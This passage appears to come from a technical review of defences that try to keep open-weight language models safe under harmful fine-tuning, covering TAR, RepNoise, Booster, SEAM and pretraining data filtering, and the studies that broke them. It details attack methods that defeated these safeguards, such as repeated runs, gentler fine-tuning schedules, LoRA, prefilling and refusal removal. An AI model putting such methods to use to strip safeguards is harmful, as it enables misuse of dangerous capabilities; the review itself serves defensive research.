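where *δ* is the disturbance, *ρ* is the largest size allowed, and *L* is the model's error on the replies it should give. The inner part finds the worst disturbance and the outer part trains the model to withstand it. T-Vaccine, a later version, saves effort by disturbing only the layers that harmful training affects most.

Booster, from the same group, targets the attacker's progress. It simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, which changes the weights from *θ* to *θ′*, and adds a penalty for how much that step helped the attacker:

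penalty = *λ* × [*L*ₕ(*θ*) − *L*ₕ(*θ′*)]

Here *λ* sets how much the penalty counts compared with the rest of the training. Suppose one simulated step lowers the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.4. The penalty is then 0.6*λ*. If training moves the weights to a point where the same step lowers the loss only from 3.0 to 2.9, the penalty falls to 0.1*λ*, and an attacker who starts from there will make slower progress.

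The Vaccine and Booster papers claim that, with their defences, more refusals survive harmful fine-tuning and models can still learn ordinary tasks. Zloczower and colleagues say that evaluations in this field typically use supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with a fixed amount of data and a limited range of settings. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, defences of this type protect less as the share of harmful examples in the data rises.

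Vaccine prepares a model for disturbances only up to size *ρ*, and Booster simulates only one step of harmful fine-tuning, so a longer attack can push the model further than either method prepared it for.

### Disrupting how the model represents harmful content

Rosati and colleagues thought it would be better to remove what the attacker is trying to recover. Fine-tuning is fast because the model already has useful internal representations of the subject, meaning patterns of activations that help it predict text about poisons or fraud. Their method, RepNoise, tries to turn those patterns into random noise, so that an attacker would have to rebuild them. It minimises a loss with three parts:

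*L* = *L*_harmless + *α* · *L*_noise − *β* · *L*ₕ

The first part is the model's error on harmless text, and keeping it low keeps the model useful. The second measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, so reducing it makes those activations more like noise. The third is the loss on harmful text with a minus sign, so training pushes that loss up. *α* and *β* weight the second and third parts.

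The noise was essential, because raising the harmful loss alone protected against weak attacks but not stronger ones. Rosati and colleagues think raising the loss only stops the model from producing harmful text and leaves most of the underlying patterns intact, so they apply the noise at every layer.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7b-chat with fine-tuning attacks that used 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers. A classifier scored the replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The table gives the scores after the weakest and the strongest of six attacks. Before the attacks, every version scored 0.05.

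| Defence | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Security Vectors (needs control of the fine-tuning) | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 |

More refusal training didn't help, which fits the idea that this training is a thin wrapper that fine-tuning easily removes. RepNoise also kept scores at 0.07 or lower when attackers trained the model to continue toxic text, compared with 0.74 for the undefended model.

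Rosati and colleagues claimed that RepNoise was the first defence for text-generating models that works after the developer has lost control of the weights. They also claimed that it protects against kinds of harm left out of its training. But the second claim holds only for examples from the same source as the training data, and an attacker can use another source.

Disrupting representations doesn't always help against fine-tuning. Representation Rerouting, a related method developed against jailbreaks, pushes a model's activations on harmful requests away from their usual pattern. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks against a model with this defence succeeded 1.4% of the time before fine-tuning attacks and 84.8% of the time afterwards.

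### Training against simulated attacks

Henderson and colleagues proposed a method, MLAC, that repeatedly attacks a model during training and adjusts it so that the attacks fail. They tested it on a small BERT-style language model that classifies text, aiming for a model that would learn to recognise people's professions well but their gender poorly. MLAC largely achieved this. A simpler version, which raised the loss on the unwanted task without simulating attacks, made the attacker's task hardly any harder.

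Tamirisa and colleagues adapted the idea to modern chat models with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They built one version to keep a model from recovering hazardous knowledge and another to keep it refusing harmful requests. In both, an inner loop attacks a copy of the model by fine-tuning it on harmful data. An outer loop then changes the original model so that it would stay safe under the same attack while keeping its ordinary abilities.

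The outer loop looks for the weights that minimise a weighted sum:

*λ*_TR · E[ *L*_TR(attack(*θ*); *D*_TR) ] + *λ*_retain · *L*_retain(*θ*; *D*_retain)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *θ* | The weights of the model the developer will release |
| attack(*θ*) | The weights of the copy after a simulated attack |
| E | The average over the attacks in the training set |
| *D*_TR | Harmful text used to test the attacked copy, separate from the text used to attack it |
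| *L*_TR | The loss after the attack, which is low if the attacked copy is still safe |
| *D*_retain | Ordinary text |
| *L*_retain | The retention loss, which is low if the original model keeps its abilities |
| *λ*_TR, *λ*_retain | Numbers that set how much each part counts |

The retention loss itself has two parts. For a piece of ordinary text *x*, it is

*L*_retain = *L*_LM(*θ*, *x*) + ‖*h*_*θ*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

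*L*_LM is the usual error in predicting the next token. The second part grows as the model's activations on the text, *h*_*θ*(*x*), move away from the activations before this stage of training, *h*₀(*x*).

The choice of *L*_TR matters a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible, as in the earlier work, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. A model that gives all 128,256 of Llama 3's tokens the same probability is only guessing, and has the highest possible entropy, ln(128,256) ≈ 11.8. TAR sets *L*_TR to minus the entropy, so the loss is lowest when the attacked copy can only guess the next token in a text about, say, dangerous pathogens. Over time, this blocked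 the simulated attacker at every step.

The version for refusals uses a different *L*_TR, which is low when the attacked copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

### The gradient shortcut

To improve *θ*, the outer loop needs a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to lower the loss. The gradient is hard to calculate because the loss depends on the attacked weights, which depend on the original weights through dozens of training steps.

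Write the attacked weights as *θ′* = *θ* + Δ(*θ*), where Δ is the total change made by the attack. The exact gradient is then

(*I* + *J*)ᵀ ∇*L*_TR(*θ′*)

∇*L*_TR(*θ′*) is the gradient at the attacked weights, which is easy to compute. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves that gradient unchanged. *J* describes how the attack would change if it started from slightly different weights. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 8 billion weights it would contain 64 billion billion numbers. Some methods avoid writing out the whole matrix, but they still have to trace the calculation back through every step of the attack.

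TAR leaves *J* out. It calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original weights. This assumes that a small change in the original weights would shift the attacked weights by the same amount. That isn't strictly true, but researchers had already used similar shortcuts successfully to train models that learn new tasks quickly.

A second shortcut is to reuse each simulated attack. A 64-step attack produces many intermediate versions of the model, each the result of a shorter attack. TAR measures the loss on several of these versions, for example every four steps, and combines the gradients. This trains the model to resist both short and long attacks without a separate simulation for each.

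### One update, with numbers

In a simplified example, a model has a single weight, currently 2.00. The training program copies the model, picks one of the simulated attacks and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps. This changes the copy's weight to 1.50.

The program then tests the copy on different hazardous text. The copy predicts it rather well, so its entropy is low and *L*_TR is too high. Suppose the gradient there is −0.3, which means a higher weight would make the attacked copy safer. The program then tests the original model on ordinary text. Suppose the gradient of the retention loss is +0.2, which means a lower weight would be slightly better for ordinary tasks.

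For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set *λ*_TR to 4 and *λ*_retain to 1, which gives

4 × (−0.3) + 1 × 0.2 = −1.0

The program moves the weight in the opposite direction to the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 2.00 + 0.1 = 2.10. The program then discards the attacked copy and starts another attack from 2.10. The real training did this 750 times, with 8 billion weights.

Before any of this, the team gave the model an ordinary safeguard by scrambling its activations on hazardous text. This safeguard was easy to remove when used alone, but without it the finished model answered 47.3% of hazardous biology questions correctly before any attack, compared with 28.1% when it was included.

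### How well TAR resisted attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 supervised fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity. The attacks usually lasted 500 steps, about eight times as long as the simulated attacks. The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%, and general knowledge with unrelated subjects from MMLU, another multiple-choice test. RMU in the table is an earlier unlearning method.

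| Subject | Hazardous knowledge, no defence | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks | General knowledge, no defence | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

On average, TAR did far better than earlier methods in these tests. The researchers concluded that strong tamper resistance may be possible for open-weight language models, which many people had doubted.

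An average overstates a defence's strength, however, because an attacker needs only one method that works. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model at 30% or lower, but six brought it back to between 52% and 68%. Those six included both attacks that used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less compute than full fine-tuning. TAR's training had simulated only attacks that used full fine-tuning.

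The team also found that they could make TAR resist a particular attack by adding a similar one to the training. In one case, this cut the model's score after such an attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. They present this as a way to patch weaknesses, but it also suggests that TAR resists mainly the kinds of attack it has seen. A developer can't patch a model after releasing it.

The defence lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average, which would put many developers off. A smaller *λ*_TR reduced this drop but gave weaker protection. With *λ*_TR at 1 instead of 4, the biology model scored 62.5% on general knowledge and 39.9% on hazardous knowledge after attacks. Honest users could still fine-tune the model. Training it on economics raised its economics score by 5 points and hardly changed its score on hazardous biology.

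The refusal version was less impressive. It made the model slightly harder to jailbreak after fine-tuning attacks, but easier to jailbreak before them. After the attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before them, the rates were 31.4% and 14.7%.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around TAR and that it should supplement other protections. They tested it only against supervised fine-tuning, and training larger models this way would take much more computing power.

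### Making harmful fine-tuning ruin the model

When TAR stopped an attack, the attacked model usually lost much of its general knowledge too. Tamirisa and colleagues regard that as the attacker's problem. Some newer defences are designed to cause this loss, because a model that will describe how to make a weapon is of little use if it can no longer write a coherent paragraph. Henderson and colleagues coined the name "self-destructing models" for models that are hard to adapt to a harmful task, but it better describes models with these newer defences.

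CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with only a fixed error message. The released model works normally, but harmful fine-tuning should make it start to fail even at ordinary conversation.

SEAM gets a similar effect by setting two gradients against each other. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient of the harmful loss and *g*_c the gradient of the model's loss on ordinary tasks, *L*_c. An attacker who takes a small step of size *η* to reduce the harmful loss changes the loss on ordinary tasks to approximately

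*L*_c(*θ* − *η g*ₕ) ≈ *L*_c(*θ*) − *η* (*g*_c · *g*ₕ)

SEAM trains the model until the gradients for ordinary tasks (*g*_c) and harmful tasks (*g*ₕ) point in opposite directions. The product *g*_c · *g*ₕ is then negative, so each small step of harmful fine-tuning raises the loss on ordinary tasks and makes the model less useful.

SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something else, without simulating an attack or using special gradients. For example, someone who asks for help with a bomb might get a well-written description of a garden. An attacker has to undo this training to make the model harmful, and SDD is designed so that undoing it also damages the model's general ability to follow instructions.

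The papers introducing all three defences claim that harmful fine-tuning leaves the attacker with a much less capable model. As with Vaccine and Booster, the usual test is a fixed run of supervised fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues point out that testers have to measure general ability throughout such an attack, because the harmful loss alone doesn't show whether the attacker ended up with a useful model.

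An attacker who triggers a model's self-destruction loses only computing time, because they still have the original download and can try again with different data or gentler training. The defence may do more harm to honest users. A security company that fine-tunes such a model on real phishing emails, to help it recognise them, could trigger the same collapse without knowing why.

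## Do the fine-tuning defences hold when others test them?

The defences mostly fail when other researchers test them. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Under attack by other researchers, the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that *TamperBench* cites. Some defences do slow attackers down or protect against weak tampering, but this is a much smaller benefit than their creators first claimed.

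### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa and colleagues weakened their claims for TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated attacks, before formally publishing their paper. In an August 2024 preprint, they said that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They had run 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the 2025 conference version, they claimed resistance to hundreds of steps, and their attacks usually lasted 500.

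The model changed between the preprint and the conference version. In October 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced on their code page that they had found contamination in some of the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, and they released a retrained version. The average score on hazardous biology after attacks was 31.3% in the preprint and 35.2% in the conference version (guessing gives 25%), a small change given how much the claim was cut. In the conference version, Tamirisa and colleagues also thank several researchers for useful discussions. Those researchers had by then found ways to break TAR.

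### Running the same attack again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested two defences, TAR and RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise tries to turn a model's internal patterns for harmful content into noise. The team downloaded the defended models and first repeated attacks that the defences' creators had run, using the same code and settings.

Fine-tuning normally involves some chance because the computer shuffles the training examples. The original tests of RepNoise ran without shuffling, so each attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights, the worst run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

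TAR also did worse when others tested it. The model had scored about 70% on hazardous biology before TAR was applied. TAR's developers reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the other brought the score back to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each scored above 60%.

The original results were genuine, and they fell within the range of the new ones. But suppose an attack works on one run in three. A researcher who tries it once will probably conclude that the defence holds. The chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in five runs is

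1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87

and the attacker can throw the failures away.

Qi and colleagues then made small changes to the attacks. The attacks became more reliable when they used Hugging Face's standard training program instead of the ones the defences' creators had written. They also found that TAR seemed to depend on the first few steps of an attack, when the model's error shot up and the large changes that followed probably broke the model. An attack that started more gently avoided this and consistently recovered most of the hazardous knowledge.

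The format of the questions also affected the scores. The original TAR model scored about 25% on hazardous biology questions, roughly what it would get by guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the written answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. The retrained model didn't have this weakness, but it had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

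RepNoise and TAR were both described by their creators as removing harmful information. Qi and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the models on data that didn't contain the information. A model can't relearn something from examples that leave it out, so if the ability returns, the information was still in the model. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, chosen for their effect on safeguards, largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers. Fine-tuning on text unrelated to biological weapons restored most of the TAR model's score on hazardous biology.

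Qi and colleagues still think such defences can be useful, but they want narrower claims, like the burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would specify which kinds of fine-tuning the model resists, at what settings and for how long.

### One set of rules for 21 models

Two defences are a small sample, and their creators had tested them in different ways. *TamperBench*, whose full version appeared in August 2026, applies the same attacks and measures to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights each. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other teams had added defences.

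The tests included nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, to imitate an accident. Six fine-tune it on harmful data in various ways, and one disturbs its activations while it runs, without changing the weights. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings in search of the most harmful result, for a total of about 7,500 attempts.

The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and a full, specific and convincing answer scores close to 1. StrongREJECT doesn't check whether the answer is correct.

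A high StrongREJECT score can be misleading, because an attack may damage a model so badly that its answers are useless. When the researchers looked only for the highest score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 59% to 18%. They therefore counted an attack only if it lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its starting value.

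Suppose a model starts at 0.45. Ten percent of that is 0.045, so the lowest acceptable score is

0.45 − 0.045 = 0.405

The model's worst case is the highest StrongREJECT score among attacks that leave its MMLU-Pro score high enough. An attack that reaches 0.92 on StrongREJECT but leaves the model at 0.30 on MMLU-Pro is excluded, while one that reaches 0.86 and leaves it at 0.41 counts.

The worst case exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. For undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective attack on 14 of the models was a type of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak. It averaged 0.84, only slightly higher than full fine-tuning on harmful data (0.82) and LoRA (0.81), so an attacker who knows only the standard methods can do almost as well.

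### What TAR's protection cost

TAR lowered the worst case from 0.88 for the undefended Llama to about 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before anyone attacked it, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Of this loss of about 27 points, some 8 came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured a much smaller average loss of 10.6 points on MMLU, an older and easier test.

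The 10% rule is relative to each model's own starting score, so an attack on the TAR model counted if the model still scored above about 0.16 afterwards. A model that weak is probably less dangerous than a StrongREJECT score of 0.76 suggests. But honest users would have little reason to choose it, and attackers could download a better model.

The researchers also applied seven defences to three models themselves, using the original papers' settings. Booster, which penalises the progress of a simulated harmful step, and SDD, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, hardly helped. With either defence, the average scores of Qwen3-8B and the chat version of Llama-3-8B after malicious attacks were within 0.04 of the undefended models' scores. T-Vaccine badly damaged the Llama models, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and their average after malicious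 attacks was still at least 0.70. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on the chat version of Llama and had no effect on the other two models.

Conclusions about defences can change quickly. In February 2026, the abstract of *TamperBench* named Triplet as a leading defence. The August version drops that statement and concludes that current defences largely fail.

### Do the defences help with accidents?

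Several defences were designed for weaker attacks than these, so *TamperBench* also tested a weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. The researchers tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR to resist this attack, then searched again for the most damaging weak and strong attacks.

Booster now did very well on Qwen3-8B, cutting the StrongREJECT score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The gains elsewhere were smaller. Booster's score fell from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B, and TAR's fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat version. Against the strong LoRA attack, every version of both defences ended at 0.82 or higher.

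A defence that stops only weak attacks might still keep a company from accidentally weakening a model's safeguards, though it won't stop a determined attacker. Such an accident could happen if the company fine-tunes a chatbot on thousands of customer conversations, a few of which contain abuse or dangerous advice. Unlike the researchers, the company isn't looking for the settings that do the most damage, so its accident could be milder than their weak attack.

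But the company may train for far more than 64 steps, and harmless data can weaken refusals too. The best evidence on harmless data comes from *TamperBench*. After harmless fine-tuning, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT, while a version with CRL, a defence that disrupts the model's internal patterns for harmful content, averaged 0.26. CRL didn't lower the MMLU-Pro score, but it made almost no difference against malicious attacks.

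Other results are less encouraging. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines Booster with Vaccine, which trains a model to keep refusing when its activations are disturbed. The paper tests the combination by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on an ordinary dataset with a little harmful data mixed in. Even the version that refused most often afterwards, which used only Booster's method, refused just 50% of the time.

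Built-in protection against accidents therefore looks possible but patchy. It can also make a model less capable. Even after tuning, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.08. This loss matters because a careful company can mix refusals into its own training data for almost nothing. Developers would have to decide whether protecting careless customers is worth giving everyone a slightly worse model.

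### Attackers can keep training

Most of these tests vary the kind of attack, but Zloczower and colleagues kept the attack the same and ran it for longer. They applied six defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples. Each training run went through the examples three times, taking 3,375 steps, and they repeated it at three learning rates. This gave 72 attacks on defended models, plus 12 on undefended ones for comparison.

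In all 72 cases, the defended model was more harmful at the end of training than at the start. Its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. Most of the increases began during the first pass through the data, about when the undefended models also became more harmful. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so the defences made practically no difference by the end.

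Zloczower and colleagues think this happens because every defence assumes a limited attack, such as the single harmful step that Booster simulates. The developer could prepare the model for a longer attack, but it has to choose the length before release, and the attacker can then use a longer one. According to an older rule of thumb the paper cites from research on attacks against AI systems, hardly any realistic attacker can make 100 attempts but not 1,000.

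The defences failed in different ways. The table shows four of the results at the highest learning rate. Capability is the average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
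| VAA on Zephyr | 0.069 or less | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model more capable as well as more harmful, perhaps because it undid some of the damage the defence had done. CTRAP is supposed to make a model collapse when someone fine-tunes it for harm, but the attacked CTRAP model lost only about an eighth of its capability.

VAA, which is related to Vaccine and disturbs the model's weights, did better. On Qwen3, harmfulness rose and then fell back, and the attacker ended up with a much less capable model. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 at every learning rate, the only clear success in the study. However, it also lowered the model's capability at release from 0.664 to 0.425.

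Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once and used one set of harmful examples. Given what Qi and colleagues found about repeated runs, another attempt to break VAA on Zephyr might succeed. The overall pattern is more reliable because it appeared in all 72 cases.

### When a model loses its abilities

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, also follow a model throughout an attack. They built their tool on Inspect, the UK institute's testing framework, and pause the fine-tuning every 100 steps to measure safety and capability. Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two:

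score at step *t* = safety(*t*) × capability(*t*)

They call the sum of this score over the 500 steps of the attack the tamper resistance integral. Multiplying the two measures gives a low score to a model that is harmless only because it has stopped working.

TAR came last of 11 models, with a score of 0.145 in the main results (the text also gives 0.161). Its safety score was high, at 0.917, but its capability score was only 0.144. Guessing on four-option questions would give a safety score of 0.75, so the TAR model got fewer questions right than it would have by guessing. It had probably stopped giving usable answers.

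Dahlgren and Muhamed's measure counts a model's collapse under attack against the defence, but Tamirisa and colleagues regard a ruined model as the attacker's problem. Their view is a fair objection to the measure when the model works well until someone attacks it. It is less convincing for TAR, because *TamperBench* found that much of the damage was there before any attack.

The highest-scoring defended model in *TamperTest* used latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training. It scored 0.321, against 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 model of the same size. Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per test, too few for a gap that small to be meaningful. An undefended Phi-3 model from Microsoft, with fewer than half as many weights, had the highest score overall, 0.358.

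### Attacks that need no training

All the defences above target fine-tuning, but an attacker doesn't have to fine-tune. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests TAR and SEAM against two simpler methods, refusal removal and prefilling. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's other abilities.

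The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful answer on one collection of harmful requests.

| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

SEAM looks like the safest model as long as its refusals are intact. But its defence is triggered only by harmful training, and removing the refusals involves none. The removal lowered the model's MMLU score slightly, from 63.0% to 61.5%.

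These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. With a single variant picked in advance, the success rate was still 58% against SEAM but only 6% against TAR. TAR did much worse in another experiment with a different set-up, where refusal removal worked 83% of the time on the same Llama model and collection of requests.

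*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same kind of failure in three other models, including a small Llama with a self-destructing safeguard and a model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. Attacks through prompts and internal activations substantially raised the models' rate of harmful answers. Developers who test only against fine-tuning can therefore miss these attacks, which people are likely to try first because they require fewer resources.

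### Training against refusal removal

Kuo and colleagues propose a remedy called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's basic idea to a different attack. At each training step, the program removes the refusals from a copy of the model and measures how easily the copy predicts harmful answers. It then adjusts the original model so that the same edit would produce a copy that is worse at predicting those answers. Another part of the training preserves the model's acceptable replies.

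On a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, ART reduced the success rate of refusal removal from 93% to 49%. It also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. The next table shows the results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where Kuo and colleagues also tried ART together with TAR.

| Model | Fine-tuning succeeds | Refusal removal succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6% | 99.0% |
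| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART alone does not protect against fine-tuning, as expected, since its training never simulates fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR helps against both attacks, so defences can complement each other, but an attacker who can choose the method would still succeed about two-thirds of the time. Nobody outside the team appears to have tested ART yet, and TAR's first results looked better than these.

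Kuo and colleagues suspect the deeper problem is that these defences leave knowledge in the model that an attacker can still reach by another method.

### Larger models and other kinds of defence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, while the leading open-weight models are many times larger. *TamperBench* ran a few attacks on larger models. A LoRA attack with only 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a StrongREJECT score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81. Size alone evidently doesn't protect a model, but neither of the larger models had any of the defences, so the tests don't show whether those defences would work better at that scale.

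There is a bigger gap in testing the models that people actually download. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests. Tools such as *TamperBench* are free, so a developer could run at least the standard attacks before release.

*TamperBench* also covers only defences that try to keep a model refusing. It didn't test models that never learned the dangerous material, which may be harder to break. In *DETER*, for example, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge while pretraining a model with 1 billion weights. They found that restoring this knowledge took over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as when they had only filtered the training documents.

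## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model work better?

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model works better than training the model to refuse or deleting the knowledge later. If a model never learned a subject, removing its refusals doesn't give it the information it needs to answer. But leaving the knowledge out won't stop someone who has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune.

Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before a model is trained, with the aim that attackers would have to teach the model that subject themselves. Ten harmful examples can undo refusal training, but teaching a model virology takes a large collection of relevant text, more training and enough skill to tell whether the answers are right.

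### How Deep Ignorance chose what to remove

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public test of this idea on language models. They trained models from scratch with and without documents related to biological weapons.

The filter started with a list of 6,178 technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods. A Llama model picked these terms out of about 15,000 scientific papers on worrying areas of biology. A program then searched about 410 million web documents for the terms and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two.

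Filtering with a word list takes little compute but is imprecise. In one test, the list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the target subject. A news report about a flu vaccine, for example, could easily contain two of the terms. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents to select which flagged documents to remove.

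The study compared two main versions of the filter. The strong filter removed every flagged document. The weak filter did the same for most of training, but used the classifier in the final stage, when the model reads a smaller set of higher-quality text that includes many scientific papers. Using the classifier reduced the share of documents removed in that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about five days on 128 high-end chips. The team released 18 versions, including some saved partway through training and some with extra safeguards. Even when the classifier checked flagged documents throughout training, filtering added less than 1% to the computation:

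2.62 × 10²⁰ ÷ 3.14 × 10²² ≈ 0.83%

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, but found that always picking the longest answer would score 46%, so they made two stricter versions. One left out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. The other hid the options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25% on both.

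| Training data | Multiple choice | Options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored roughly 10 points above chance on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because the options contained clues. With the options hidden, they did about as well as guessing. Their general abilities barely changed. But even the unfiltered model was weaker than other open models of its size, so these tests may not show how much filtering would weaken a leading model.

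### How long the ignorance lasted

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about dangerous biology. They report that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, while earlier defences had failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't bring back any of the knowledge. This matters for ordinary developers, who can accidentally weaken a model's refusals but are unlikely to teach it about bioweapons that way.

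10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. Four of these attacks took about 17 hours in total on two chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one attack would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had the data.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect getting the data to be harder, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the difficulty, because it includes the cost of the test questions, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database. Text that would really help someone build a weapon should be harder to find than these papers, but nobody has measured how much harder.

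The team also trained models on versions of the dangerous papers that an AI model had rewritten to include errors. This seemed to slow relearning slightly, but it often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Giving the model the missing information

A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. An agent that can search the web could find such text itself.

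Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activations, helped here. Models with this safeguard often failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. Adding it to filtering also gave better protection against some other attacks. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the summaries, none of the defences worked.

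O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. This argument is fair for a single fact, but less reassuring when a capable agent can read fifty papers, work out how they fit together and explain the result to a beginner.

### Why deleting knowledge later works less well

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. Unlearning tries to delete the knowledge afterwards. The usual method for comparison is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes the model to minimise

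‖*h*_*θ*(*x*_f) − *c u*‖² + *α* ‖*h*_*θ*(*x*_r) − *h*₀(*x*_r)‖²

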